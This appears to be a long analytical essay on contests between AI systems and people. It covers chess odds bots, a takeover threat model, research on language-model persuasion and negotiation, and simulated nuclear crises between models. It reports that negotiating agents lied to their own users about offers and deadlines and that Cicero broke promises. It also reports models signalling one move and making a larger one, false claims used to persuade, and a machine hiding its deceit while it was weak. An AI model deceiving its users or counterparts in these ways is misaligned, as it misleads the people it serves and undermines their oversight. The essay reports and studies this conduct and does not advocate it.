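| Rook | Jerusalem field (average 2166) | 90 minutes + 30 seconds a move | 71% |

Benjamin won his first two games. After the first day, Kaufman's team let Leela search 30,000 positions per move instead of 20,000, reasoning that a player with an hour to think would see more than the hurried opponent they had planned for. Leela won one of the remaining five games and drew the rest. Five games are too few to show that the change caused the better results, but a player who relies on an opponent's mistakes needs to know which mistakes to expect.

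### A queen for a knight

In March 2026, Kaufman offered $300 to the first titled player who could come out ahead over 30 consecutive blitz games against a bot that gave up its queen for one of the opponent's knights. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) reports that the bot scored over 86 percent against strong players in the first 300 games, played at three minutes per game. Kaufman therefore allowed an extra second per move, but several grandmasters still failed to come close.

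Jeffery Xiong, whose FIDE blitz rating is over 2700, won 20 to 14 after losing more than he won on his first day. He said that practicing against the full queen-odds bot had helped. Beating the bot took more than 70 moves on average, because it often closed the position so that its opponent could not make progress without giving material back. Over a game that long, a second per move adds up to more than a minute.

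Christopher Whittington, a chess programmer, objected in *Queen for Knight challenge* (2026) that blitz proves nothing, because people make silly errors when they hurry. Kaufman agreed that the bot's rating would be several hundred points lower in long games. But he said it was hard to persuade titled players to play slowly for small prizes, and that longer games make cheating harder to detect. The project then opened a blitz challenge at odds of two knights, which has no published result. The best evidence about slow play is still the Jerusalem event and Benjamin's match.

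### What is left of titotal's argument

In one-minute games at queen odds, where Leela starts without its queen, it won 338, drew 50 and lost 58 against people with Lichess ratings above 3000. Kaufman, a 78-year-old grandmaster, usually loses to the queen-odds bot at blitz but usually beats it when he has more time. Since titotal has Lichess ratings of only 1200 at blitz and 1600 in slower games, the handicap that made titotal the clear favorite against Stockfish would probably not be enough against Leela.

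titotal's experiment therefore greatly underestimated how much skill can recover. But the odds bots do not do better by being stronger chess players in general, since the moves that make them dangerous to people would be mistakes against another engine. They have practiced starting from behind, and they have learned what people get wrong. Skill at an even game is a poor guide to skill at recovering from a bad start, just as KataGo's rating was a poor guide to how it would handle a ring of stones.

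titotal's more general claim survives. Graham Laight pointed out in the discussion of the queen-for-knight challenge that these engines cannot win, or even draw, unless the human blunders. That is true when the handicap is large enough to leave the engine in a lost position, and it explains why thinking time matters so much.

The knight-odds bot can also fall into traps. *Beating Leela Knight Odds With A Gambit By Paul Morphy* describes its writer's win against the bot with an opening line some 250 years old. In *What is the biggest odds that engines will be able to beat*, Blass, who organized the Jerusalem event, expects that top players who could only break even with a bot in slow games would learn from the experience and win a rematch. Xiong's improvement after his first day fits that prediction, though he was playing blitz. Blass doubts that Leela will ever beat the best players at rook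 odds in slow games, while Kaufman's team expects that it will.

### What chess leaves out

titotal accepts that the experiment says very little about what would count as an extra queen in a conflict with a real machine. Some of what chess leaves out would help the machine. A chess player cannot invent a new kind of piece or persuade the other side's bishop to defect. titotal lists new technology, secret information and betrayal among the things that favor the more intelligent side outside chess. A machine that won people over would gain resources and take them from its opponents at the same time.

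The machine could also prepare in secret. Unlike chess players, people might not know they were in a contest. One reader objected that titotal's argument depends on discovering the machine early, even though detecting deceit is itself a contest of intelligence and a hostile machine would not reveal itself while it was weak. This is a serious objection, because resources that nobody knows they need to use are like titotal's rook, stuck in its corner. But the objection assumes that the machine can hide well from the start. People might catch earlier, clumsier systems trying to deceive them and be on their guard.

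Other differences would help people. Chess has no unknown facts, so Leela can calculate the consequences of a move, and its developers could give it hundreds of thousands of practice games against imitation humans. To disable an army, a machine would have to learn how the equipment worked and how the officers would react. It could discover some of this only through physical experiments, which would risk exposure and take time however fast the machine thought. If people noticed, the delay would give them time to think, which was worth hundreds of Elo points in chess. Wiener's worry about speed therefore applies less to a plan that depends on slow experiments.

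People can also cooperate, whereas the players in Jerusalem played alone and could not consult a computer. With Stockfish's help, a player with an extra rook would almost certainly have beaten Leela, because Stockfish seldom makes the mistakes that Leela's odds play depends on. Similarly, titotal suggests that a less intelligent machine under people's control might help them defeat a smarter one. That would work only if the less intelligent machine kept helping them, which is easier to count on with a chess program than with a system with its own goals.

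The imbalance in resources could also be much larger than a missing queen. titotal imagines all the world's armies united against a machine that still depends on people for its electricity and servers, and writes that it would be hard to outthink a missile on its way to the server farm. Another reader replied that the machine might be the one launching the missile. Who is right depends largely on whether people would keep cooperating with one another, or whether the machine could persuade some of them to help it.

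## Persuasion and bargaining: language models dealing with people

A machine that owned nothing could still gain resources by persuading people. In text conversations, language models now change people's minds more than champion debaters and professional fundraisers do. They bargain less reliably than they persuade, and some give away advantages they have correctly identified. People who lose out in these exchanges often don't notice.

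### Learning to persuade without a game to win

Ataraxos learned to bluff because bluffing won games of Stratego. Conversations have no set rule for winning, and language models get much of their skill with people from human writing, which is full of arguments, sales pitches, flattery and lies. A model that learns to continue such text also learns a good deal about how people influence one another.

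Developers then adjust the model using people's ratings of its answers. This training rewards answers that people like, and raters who can't check an answer may prefer one that merely sounds convincing. It can also make the model too agreeable. Li and Shi (2026) argue in *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?* that such training teaches a model to defer to whoever is speaking to it, even if that person is bargaining against the model's user.

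A developer can also aim for persuasion directly. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025, later published in Science) reports three experiments in which 76,977 British adults discussed political issues with language models. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100, and the researchers compared their final ratings with those of a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

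The researchers used 56,283 of the conversations to train a version of GPT-4o to predict which replies would change people's minds. At each turn, the persuading model wrote at least 12 possible replies, and the system sent the one predicted to be most persuasive. This resembles Ashby's recipe of random changes and a test, with a change of opinion as the test instead of checkmate. Choosing replies this way raised the effect of a small open model, Llama 3.1 8B, from about 6 points to 9, which made it at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Training models to imitate the most persuasive conversations made no significant difference.

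### Right and wrong advice in a quiz

In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) tested persuasion with quiz questions, which, unlike political opinions, have correct answers. This let them measure whether a persuader left people better or worse informed. They recruited 1,242 people online. Some took a ten-question quiz alone. Others took it while chatting with a persuader, either another participant or Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They knew the persuader could be a person or an AI, but not which.

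Each question had two answers, and the persuader received secret instructions, chosen at random, to argue for the right or the wrong one. Quiz takers earned money for correct answers, while human persuaders earned money when the quiz taker chose the answer they were urging. The two sides' interests agreed on some questions and conflicted on others, and the quiz taker didn't know which.

Quiz takers chose the answer Claude urged 67.5 percent of the time and the answer a person urged 59.9 percent of the time. Claude's lead was 3.5 percentage points when it argued for the right answer and 10.3 when it argued for the wrong one. The effect on the quiz takers' scores went both ways:

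| Quiz taker's situation | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Alone | 70.2% |
| Claude urging the right answer | 82.4% |
| A person urging the right answer | 78.0% |
| Claude urging the wrong answer | 55.1% |
| A person urging the wrong answer | 62.4% |

Guessing between two answers would be right 50 percent of the time, so Claude's bad advice removed about three-quarters of the advantage that people's own knowledge gave them over guessing. They still rejected its wrong answers more often than they accepted them.

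A follow-up used DeepSeek v3, a Chinese model. It was significantly more persuasive than people only when it urged wrong answers, which 34.7 percent of quiz takers accepted, compared with 28.2 percent for human persuaders. The share of correct answers rose from 75.3 percent to 83.6 percent with DeepSeek's good advice and fell to 57.8 percent with its bad advice. The comparison with people is weaker than in the first experiment, because the follow-up had no human persuaders and reused the earlier human results. Liu and colleagues note that because quiz takers already knew most of the answers, bad advice could lower their scores more than good advice could raise them.

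The models' advantage shrank as the quiz went on. Claude began about 13 points ahead of the human persuaders and lost about one point per question, which would leave it some 4 points ahead at the tenth. DeepSeek started about 7 points ahead and lost 0.8 points per question. The human persuaders' success did not change. Most of Claude's decline came on questions where it was urging the wrong answer. If a quiz taker stayed at least 80 percent confident in the right answer while Claude argued against it, Claude's success with that person then fell from 72.6 to 60.5 percent. The same kind of failure made no significant difference to a human persuader's success.

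People can therefore learn to distrust a persuasive model, even within ten questions. But they had to know some of the answers well enough to notice when it was wrong, and people seldom know that much when they most need advice.

### Facts, true and false

In their political experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues told the models to use one of eight strategies. Providing facts and evidence worked best, moving opinion by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a model told only to be as persuasive as it could. Two methods with good support in research on human persuaders, appealing to listeners' moral values and drawing out listeners' own experiences, did worse than the plain instruction.

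Information about the listener hardly helped the models persuade people. The researchers gave models people's earlier opinions and reasons, and in some versions also their age, gender and politics. This added 0.43 points on average and never more than 1. Admiral Nelson, by contrast, won by knowing his particular enemies.

Bigger models were more persuasive, by about 1.6 points for every tenfold increase in the computation used to train them. Later training mattered more. Two versions of GPT-4o, thought to be the same size, differed by 3.5 points, and the more persuasive one also made far more false claims. Its claims were accurate 62 percent of the time when it was told to use facts, compared with 78 percent under other instructions. The most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions had an estimated effect of 15.9 points, or 26.5 among people who had disagreed at the start.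 Nearly 30 percent of the claims in those conversations were inaccurate.

The false claims don't seem to be what persuades people. When the researchers told one model to make information up, it said more false things but was no more persuasive. More likely, a model told to produce many facts runs short of true ones and starts adding false ones. The listener still ends up with false beliefs.

### Champion debaters and professional fundraisers

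Beating paid volunteers is a low standard. For *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) recruited people more likely to be persuasive. They held a tournament among 1,154 volunteers and invited the top performers back. They also hired 56 debaters who had reached at least the semifinals of major international competitions, including four world champions. The debaters chose the issues, had about eight paid hours to research them and could win up to £1,000. The researchers also hired professional canvassers, who had typically held about 10,000 conversations in their careers.

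The models came from several companies and included Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Grok 4.20. Conversations typically lasted 14 minutes, and the researchers did not tell participants whether they were talking to a person or a machine.

| Human persuaders | Change in opinion (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary volunteers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best volunteers from the tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
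| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Champion debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Champion debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

None of the 275 volunteers and debaters had an estimated effect as large as the models' average. Among people who initially opposed a policy, 48 percent of those who talked to a model ended up supporting it, compared with 24 to 34 percent of those who talked to a human persuader, depending on the persuader's group.

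Go players improved by studying the programs that beat them, so the researchers gave 43 of the debaters the same chance. For eight hours, the debaters practiced against the AI, reviewed their old conversations and looked at what the AI would have written in their place. Afterward, they wrote longer messages with about 50% more checkable claims. Their persuasive effect rose by one point, which could easily be luck.

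The debaters took about 95 seconds to write a reply of 54 words, while the models produced 294 words in under a second. When the researchers made the models write at the debaters' length and speed, the number of checkable claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12, and the models' lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The models' conversations still ran longer, with 6.4 exchanges on average to the debaters' 4.7.

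The models win mainly by being faster. Wiener said a machine could outdo people this way without being more intelligent. When limited to the time and space a human debater has, a model is about as persuasive as a very good human. But nobody outside an experiment makes the model wait 92 seconds, so the people it tries to persuade face it at full speed. The experiment may slightly exaggerate the models' advantage, because the debaters could not paste in answers written in advance, which real campaigners can do.

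A language model also outperformed professional canvassers at raising money. Participants received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children after talking to either Claude Opus 4.6 or a canvasser from a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for the charity. The canvassers increased the average gift by 6.6 pence and Claude by 21.3 pence. Giving away pennies from an unexpected bonus is easier than setting up a monthly donation, so the ratio may not hold for larger gifts.

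The models' effect on opinion had mostly worn off between five and ten months later, falling from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. Claude no longer had any detectable effect on donations after four and a half months. A campaign could avoid this by talking to people the week before an election, but participants in the experiments were paid for their time, and few voters would give a stranger's chatbot 14 minutes. Friends, doctors and others whom people already trust might also be more persuasive than the strangers in these experiments.

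The share of false claims in a conversation had almost no relation to whether participants felt the persuader had lied or made things up. They felt they had learned a lot from false claims, just as they did from true ones. Unlike the quiz takers, they had no questions whose answers they already knew.

### Cicero and the game of broken promises

A negotiator has to know what to ask for as well as how to persuade. Diplomacy, a board game about the conquest of Europe, tests both. Seven players bargain in private and then all move at once, and nothing makes them keep their promises. In 2022 Meta's program Cicero played 40 games in an online league against people who didn't know it was a program. It scored more than twice the human average and finished in the top tenth of those who played more than one game. One part of Cicero predicted the other players' moves and chose a plan. A language model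 trained on people's Diplomacy messages wrote messages to the other players that fit the plan.

Meta presented Cicero as largely honest because it was meant to write only messages that matched its plans at the time. Peter Park and colleagues later disputed this. In one of their examples, Cicero, playing France, agreed with Germany on a move against England, then promised to protect England from such a move. Even without such a scheme, a program that tells the truth about its plans and then changes them leaves its allies with a false belief. This problem also matters in simulated nuclear crises, where actions can differ from signals.

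*More Victories, Less Cooperation* (2024) suggests that Cicero won by tactics, regardless of what it told people. In 24 new games, between two and four people played against copies of Cicero, which won 20. Cicero held 99 of the 168 seats, so if every seat had been equally likely to win, it would have won about 14 games, with about a 1 percent chance of winning 20 or more. People could usually tell which players were Cicero, especially if they had played against it before, but they still usually lost. The accusation of deception may still be right, since a program can break promises even when it doesn't need to in order to win.

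### A market run by agents

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) tested what happens when programs bargain for people on both sides. In December 2025, Claude interviewed 69 of the company's employees for a few minutes each about what they wanted to sell and buy. Agents then traded for them for a week on the company's messaging system, each with $100 to spend. The agents listed items, made offers and closed deals without checking with anyone, and one bought a man a snowboard he already owned. In the market whose results were binding, the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the employees then brought in the goods and exchanged them.

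The company also ran three other versions of the market, whose deals were only for study. In the real market and one of the others, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then Anthropic's best model. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model. The same item could sell in several versions with different agents, so the company could compare the prices to measure what a better agent was worth.

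As a seller, Opus got $2.68 more on average than Haiku did for the same item, and as a buyer it paid $2.45 less. In one case, Opus sold a broken folding bike for $65, and Haiku sold the same bike to the same buyer for $38. Anthropic compares the average gaps with the median price of $12, and they are about a fifth of that. The average price of $20.05 is a fairer comparison because the gaps are also averages, and they are about an eighth of it. People in the real market made between five and six deals each, so at that rate a weak agent would cost its owner roughly $14 in a week. People with Opus also completed about two more deals.

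The owners hardly noticed the disadvantage. On a scale from 1 (unfair to one side) to 7 (unfair to the other), they rated deals by Opus 4.05 on average and deals by Haiku 4.06. Of 28 people who had Haiku in one mixed market and Opus in the other, 17 preferred their results with Opus and 11 preferred their results with Haiku. Chance could easily produce that split, but so could a real preference shared by three people in five, so the experiment doesn't show that the disadvantage was invisible. Participants also had one advantage over ordinary customers in noticing it, because they saw the results of all four markets side by side instead of just one.

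As far as Anthropic could tell, people could not make up for a weak agent by giving it tougher instructions. Buyers who asked for aggressive bargaining paid no less than other buyers. Sellers who asked for it got about $6 more, but nearly all of that difference was because they had set higher asking prices.

The volunteers worked for the company that makes the agents and traded with colleagues for small sums. A car dealer would have more reason to look for weaknesses in a customer's agent. The agents also bargained only with each other, so the prices do not show how well Claude would bargain with a person.

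### Knowing what the other side wants

In *PieArena*, Zhu, Cui and colleagues (2026) had models bargain with business students at the end of a negotiation course. In one exercise the students tried to sell a property to GPT-5, and in another they negotiated the terms of a job with it. GPT-5 did at least as well as the students.

The job exercise involves two skills, finding a trade that creates a joint gain and securing a good share of that gain. Suppose an employer would gain $6,000 if an applicant started a month early, and the early start would cost the applicant $2,000. Agreeing to the early start creates a joint gain of $4,000. If the salary rises by $3,000 in return, the applicant gets $1,000 of that gain and the employer gets $3,000. If it rises by $5,000, the applicant gets $3,000 and the employer gets $1,000.

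Zhu and colleagues measured the first skill by having two copies of the same model negotiate with each other. Pairs of students captured 87 percent of the largest possible joint gain, pairs of GPT-5 captured 96 percent, and pairs of Claude Opus 4.5 captured 80 percent. Opus pairs reached 90 percent when the researchers had the model track what the other side wanted and plan each round. The researchers also put the lie rate of Gemini 3 Pro at about 40 percent and that of GPT-5.2 at 34 percent, while models from xAI, the company behind Grok, had rates below or slightly above 10 percent.

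Other studies found that models were bad at negotiating payment. In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues, 2026), two copies of Qwen3-235B negotiated the sale of a car, covering ten terms from the price to the warranty. In some negotiations, one side received a ranked list of the other's priorities. A seller who knows the buyer badly wants a luxury interior should charge for it.

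The researchers scored results from 0 (no better than walking away) to 1 (the best possible deal). When neither side had a list, buyers averaged 0.65 and sellers 0.45. When only the seller had one, the buyers' average rose to 0.72 and the sellers' fell to 0.40. The sellers' fall is small enough to be due to chance, but they did not benefit from having the list, and more negotiations ended without a deal.

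In their written reasoning, the sellers correctly identified the buyer's priorities, but they then offered the buyer those things without asking for much in return. The final price depended much more on the first price mentioned than on how much price mattered to either side. Making the agents write down before each offer what they would give and what they wanted for it did not lead to more efficient deals. The Gemini models that won at rock-paper-scissors only had to predict the next move, whereas a negotiator has to use a prediction over many turns.

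Qian, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining*, found similar generosity in older models. Groups of three players traded colored chips that were worth different amounts to each player. If one player values a blue chip at 20 cents and another at 90, a trade can create 70 cents for them to share. At the middle of three difficulty levels, groups of people captured 59 percent of the possible gains and groups of GPT-4o captured 62 percent. But people mostly asked for as many chips as they offered, while the models sometimes offered five for one.

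Generous traders can do well together because each benefits from the others' generosity. A generous trader would probably do badly against a hard bargainer, but the study didn't test this because people and models never traded with each other. Qian and colleagues suggest that training on cooperative conversations may have made the models too willing to concede, which fits Li and Shi's argument about deference.

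GPT-5's results against the students show that language models do not have to concede too much. Bargaining ability varies a great deal between models, and a customer could not guess it from how well a model explains what the other side wants.

### Whose side the agent is on

Whether people should welcome these skills depends heavily on whom the agent serves. An agent that talks a phone company into lowering a bill helps its user, but the same agent working for the phone company would cost the user money. An agent can also fall between these cases by working for someone but serving them badly.

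Li and Shi tested for this with cases such as a used-car sale. The seller asks $15,000 but would take $12,000, and tells the agent to keep the lower figure secret. An agent can fail by revealing that figure, giving in when the buyer threatens to leave, or mentioning that the seller is eager. It can also fail by being so guarded that it refuses its own user's reasonable requests. Nine of the 13 models failed in fewer than a fifth of the tests. Three failed in more than half, mostly by refusing their own users. GPT-5, which had held its own against business students, was among the three and failed 93 percent of a second set of tests. An agent that bargains well in one setting can therefore be nearly useless to its user in another. Li works for Pine AI, which sells agents that negotiate bills, so the company has an interest in the problem, although the results don't make such agents look good.

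*Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around* (Pan, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) compared agents that had only written instructions with agents that could consult a user, simulated by another language model, during the negotiation. Over seven games and eight models, agents with a user present earned 13.7 percent more on average. They also misled or wrongly pressured the other side about twice as often.

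In 14.3 percent of games, agents with a user present misbehaved toward that user. One told its user that the other side was offering $52 when the offer was $48. Another said it would close the deal in two minutes unless the user objected, although the game had no time limit. The misconduct was unrelated to how much the agents earned, so a user could not have detected it from the final payment alone, and an agent that earned good money might have lied to get its user's consent.

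Political persuasion raises the same question of loyalty on a larger scale. A small charity could use a model to compete with richer rivals. But Hackenburg and colleagues point out that if every campaign uses the same few models, influence may pass to the companies that build them, because those companies can decide which positions their models will argue for. A campaign might pay for a model without knowing that its opponent's model is less restricted in what it will argue.

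Customers usually protect themselves from bad service by leaving, but this protection is also weaker when they don't notice their losses. People who think their Haiku agents made fair deals have no reason to switch, and voters who enjoyed a conversation full of false claims have no reason to complain. Letting users read their agents' messages would help against outright lies. In Pan and colleagues' games, the user couldn't see the negotiation, and reading it would have revealed the $48 offer. But the messages in which Haiku sold a broken bike for $38 would look like an ordinary sale unless the reader knew that another agent had sold the same bike for $65.

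## Simulated nuclear crises between language models

Kenneth Payne, a professor of strategy at King's College London, had three language models play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 simulated crises for *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026). The model that best forecast its rivals' moves also threatened most often to destroy their cities.

### The rules of the game

The players were OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. Each pair met six times and each model played itself once, for 329 turns in all. One side led State Alpha, which had 1,944 nuclear warheads and 16 army divisions, and the other led State Beta, which had 347 warheads and 140 divisions. Payne based the states loosely on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960.

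Both sides chose at the same time from a ladder of 30 options. Eight were concessions, from a symbolic gesture to complete surrender, and one returned all forces to their starting positions. Eleven were diplomatic, economic or conventional military measures. The other ten were nuclear, ending with an attack on the enemy's capital and population centers. Each option had a value, from −95 for surrender to 1,000 for that final attack, but the models received only the descriptions.

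The side that chose the higher option gained territory in proportion to the gap. A lead of five points won the game outright, and otherwise the side with more territory at the end won. Every nuclear move carried a 5 to 15 percent chance of an accident, which pushed the move one to three steps up the ladder. Only the side that had the accident knew that the escalation was accidental.

### One turn, and where deception comes in

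Each turn had three steps. Take the last turn of a 40-turn game in which Claude, leading a declining great power, faced GPT-5.2.

In the reflection step, a model assessed the crisis, its own abilities and whether the rival's past signals had matched its actions. Claude assessed its military position as catastrophic. In the forecast step, the model predicted the rival's next move. Claude expected a move much less severe than the one it was about to make. In the decision step, the model issued a public signal of its intentions and separately chose an action, which did not have to match the signal. Claude signaled that it would move battlefield nuclear weapons forward, an option worth 175, but chose to target major cities and demand surrender, an option worth 850.

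Payne measures deception by the gap between signal and action, here 675 points, and counts the two as matching if they are within 50 points. GPT-5.2's signals and actions matched 75 percent of the time, Claude's 72 percent and Gemini's 50 percent. Claude's matched 84 percent of the time at low levels of conflict, but at levels between 200 and 500 its action went beyond its signal 70 percent of the time. In *Shall we play a game?* (2026), a post about the study, Payne quotes Claude reasoning that its rival expects more restraint and that a dramatic escalation will exploit the mistake.

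One weakness of the measure is that each side saw the other's signal only on the following turn, next to the action it was supposed to announce. A false signal could not mislead the opponent about that action, and the game ended before GPT-5.2 could act on Claude's last one. A model could still mislead its opponent by building a reputation and then breaking with it, or by making empty threats about later turns. The figures are good evidence that the models' words and actions differed, but weaker evidence that the false signals fooled anyone.

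### Who won, and what a deadline changed

Leaving out the games that models played against themselves, the results were:

| Model | Wins without a deadline | Wins with a deadline | All wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 of 6 (100%) | 2 of 6 (33%) | 8 of 12 (67%) |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 of 4 (0%) | 6 of 8 (75%) | 6 of 12 (50%) |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 (25%) | 3 of 8 (38%) | 4 of 12 (33%) |

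GPT-5.2 usually stayed below the level of nuclear use when there was no deadline, and its rivals learned that they could safely escalate further. Its behavior changed when there was a deadline. In one scenario, the side holding more territory after 15 turns would win a whole mining concession. GPT-5.2 was behind on the fifteenth turn, reasoned that it would have no later turn to recover, and won with a battlefield nuclear strike.

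Claude's forecasts missed by 85 points on average, compared with 97 for GPT-5.2 and 149 for Gemini, but one was wrong at a decisive moment. On turn 11 of a 12-turn game, Claude led GPT-5.2 by 3.98 points, thought its rival's resolve might be weakening and predicted that it would stage a nuclear demonstration. Instead, GPT-5.2 threatened Claude's cities and won. Like Admiral Nelson, Claude was relying on its opponent's record, but that record came from earlier turns, when GPT-5.2 was not yet running out of time.

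The number of games is very small. GPT-5.2 lost all three of its open-ended games against Claude and won all three with a deadline. If deadlines made no difference, three wins and three losses would be split this way by chance about one time in 20. The deadline games also used different scenarios, so Payne could not fully separate the deadline's effect from the scenario's.

A simpler experiment does separate them. In *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (Chupilkin, 2026), two copies of a model repeatedly chose between attacking and doing nothing, and the first attack ended the game. Each side did best if it attacked alone, second best if neither attacked, worse if both attacked, and worst if only the other side attacked. Four models played 80 games under each set of conditions, and no game lasted more than ten rounds.

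| Condition | Games that ended in war |
|---|---|
| Players don't know when the game will end | 65% |
| Players know it will last ten rounds | 100% |
| Three players instead of two | 81% |
| Players can exchange public messages | 42.5% |

The first two conditions differed only in what the players knew about when the game would end. Peace unravels backward from the last round, as cooperation does in Ismail's centipede game. This evidence makes Payne's deadline effect more believable than his own few games could.

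### Threats, battlefield strikes and attacks on cities

Accounts of Payne's study often mix up its nuclear figures. The university's release, *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (King's College London, 2026), uses 95 percent for threats in its headline and for battlefield use further down. In the paper, at least one side made a nuclear threat or show of force in every game, and both sides did so in 95 percent of games. At least one side reached the level of battlefield use, also in 95 percent of games.

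| Level reached | Claude | Gemini | GPT-5.2 | At least one side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear threat or show of force | 100% | 100% | 93% | 100% |
| Battlefield use | 86% | 79% | 64% | 95% |
| Threat to destroy cities | 64% | 29% | 36% | 76% |
| Attack on cities | 0% | 7% | 14% | 3 times |

The 95 percent rate of battlefield use in the second row may be somewhat too high. Payne counts every move worth 450 or more as battlefield use, but two of those moves are threats against cities, with no weapon fired. Payne mentions three occasions on which a side made such a threat before anyone had used a weapon.

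Only one of the three attacks on cities was deliberate. Gemini chose it in a scenario in which players were told that whoever struck first would probably survive. In the other two, GPT-5.2 chose lesser moves, which the accident rule turned into all-out war. A critic on the forum LessWrong objects to that rule in *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*. The steps near the top of the ladder are indeed large, since an accident could turn strikes on military targets into an attack on the capital. GPT-5.2's two attacks are evidence that it would escalate close to all-out war, but not that it would choose to destroy a city.

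Nuclear moves rarely made the other side back down. Payne writes in his post that rivals de-escalated 25 percent of the time after battlefield use, and Axios' *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026) gives the same figure. In the paper, 25 percent is the rate after all nuclear moves, including threats. For moves worth 450 or more, the paper gives a rate of 18 percent in one passage and 14 percent in another.

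When the models de-escalated, they used less violence, but they never chose any of the eight concessions. Their mildest move was to return to the starting positions, which they did in 7 percent of their choices.

### What the score rewarded

The scoring makes the refusal to concede less surprising. It was zero-sum, so a concession gave territory to the other side and no reply could leave both better off. In a real nuclear crisis, the opposing governments also share an interest in surviving. In the simulation, no territory changed hands if both sides chose the same option, whether that was holding military exercises or firing nuclear weapons at each other. Strikes reduced both sides' forces, but the published scoring did not count civilian deaths. Payne assumed that the models would pursue the security of the state, but writes that the code does not make this explicit.

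The scenarios pushed the models in the same direction. In one, Payne wrote that success required "decisive nuclear action". In another, he wrote that the nuclear taboo existed for good reason but that a regime facing destruction had to consider all options. He also described Beta's leader to the models as unpredictable and tolerant of risk, so a model that led Beta and boasted of its unpredictability was partly playing the part it had been given. Payne answers that each model played both sides and kept its own habits. This is a fair defense of the differences between the models, but it doesn't explain how far all of them escalated.

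Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, suggest another cause, which is plausible but untested. Writings on nuclear strategy are mostly about threats and resolve, and governments publicly exaggerate how willing they are to use their weapons. A model trained on these texts is given little material on how to accept a defeat or stop a nuclear war once it has begun.

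### No people to compare with

No humans played these simulations, although the newsletter Import AI (2026) reported that the models used nuclear weapons more often and earlier than humans in the same scenarios. Payne compares the models with governments, none of which has used a nuclear weapon since 1945, but no government has faced the simulations' rules. Students playing for territory in a classroom might also have used nuclear weapons. Panda and Reddie argue that games of this kind produce data about language models, not about how people behave in war.

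The closest human comparison is from 2024, when Max Lamparth and colleagues gave national-security experts and older models the same simulated crisis between the United States and China, in a game with no nuclear options. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) summarizes the study as finding that the models could be more aggressive than the experts and changed their answers with the scenario. A policy brief from Stanford's AI institute, HAI, describes another 2024 experiment, in which older models ran eight simulated nations at once. Most of the models escalated, often suddenly, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons.

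Nobody appears to have published a rerun of Payne's tournament with newer models. But GPT-5.2 took part in two other experiments in 2026, and its behavior varied widely.

| Experiment | GPT-5.2's task | How often it reached nuclear use |
|---|---|---|
| Payne, no deadline | Lead a nuclear power | 17% of games |
| Payne, deadline | Lead a nuclear power | 100% of games |
| Touchent | Advise a player who is expected to win | 93–100% of runs |
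| Jensen and colleagues | Advise a real government | Under 2% of answers |

Jensen and colleagues, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies and the company Scale AI, asked eight models to recommend one of five responses in 76 crises written by experts, with no score to win. Every model recommended using nuclear weapons in fewer than 2 percent of answers, but threatening to use them in 8 to 22 percent. When the researchers added sentences saying that the nation's survival was at stake and raising the possibility of a strategic nuclear strike, GPT-5.2 chose nuclear threats or use 4.2 percentage points more often, and no model rose by more than 8.3. Urgent wording alone therefore probably doesn't explain Payne's results. A score to win and a rival that also escalates turn after turn are more likely explanations, but no experiment has varied them separately.

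In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, Touchent (2026) told models in a prompt that their leaders expected them to win, and that launching a nuclear weapon would destroy an opponent who could not retaliate. He presented the decision as a move in a board game because several models, especially Claude Sonnet, refused to answer when asked directly about nuclear use.

That detail bears on whether Payne's models treated their crises as fiction, which he did not test. His states had invented names and his leaders had character sketches. If models will do things in a game that they refuse to discuss as real possibilities, their moves in games may be more extreme than the advice they would give in a real crisis. This is only partly reassuring, since someone who wanted such advice could describe the real crisis as a game.

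In *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, a reply published by the British defense think tank RUSI, Leo Keay, who builds on Payne's work, reached a less alarming conclusion. Keay thinks abstract scenarios reveal little about real escalation. Keay's simulations run concrete cases, such as a war over Taiwan in 2030, hundreds of times. Nuclear weapons tend to appear when one side is about to lose a regional war, and their use usually stays limited. The most common endings are stalemates, pauses and hard bargaining, whereas 86 percent of games in Payne's tournament ended in a knockout.

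Keay's reply gives no figures. Its design favors restraint because it requires the model to weigh escalation against restraint before deciding and gives it lessons from earlier war games. The results agree with Keay's exercises with human players, but this is weak confirmation because the model had been exposed to similar material. Together, Keay and Payne show how much the result depends on what the designer tells the model to prioritize.

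### When winning leaves both sides worse off

GPT-5.2 was losing to Gemini on turn 19, the second-to-last turn of their game. It announced several battlefield strikes and ordered exactly those, but an accident turned them into an attack on cities. Gemini had predicted a conventional offensive, partly on the calculation that its 95 percent nuclear superiority would frighten GPT-5.2. GPT-5.2 outwitted Gemini and won, but the game stopped as soon as one side was far enough ahead, whereas a real state with Gemini's arsenal could have fired back.

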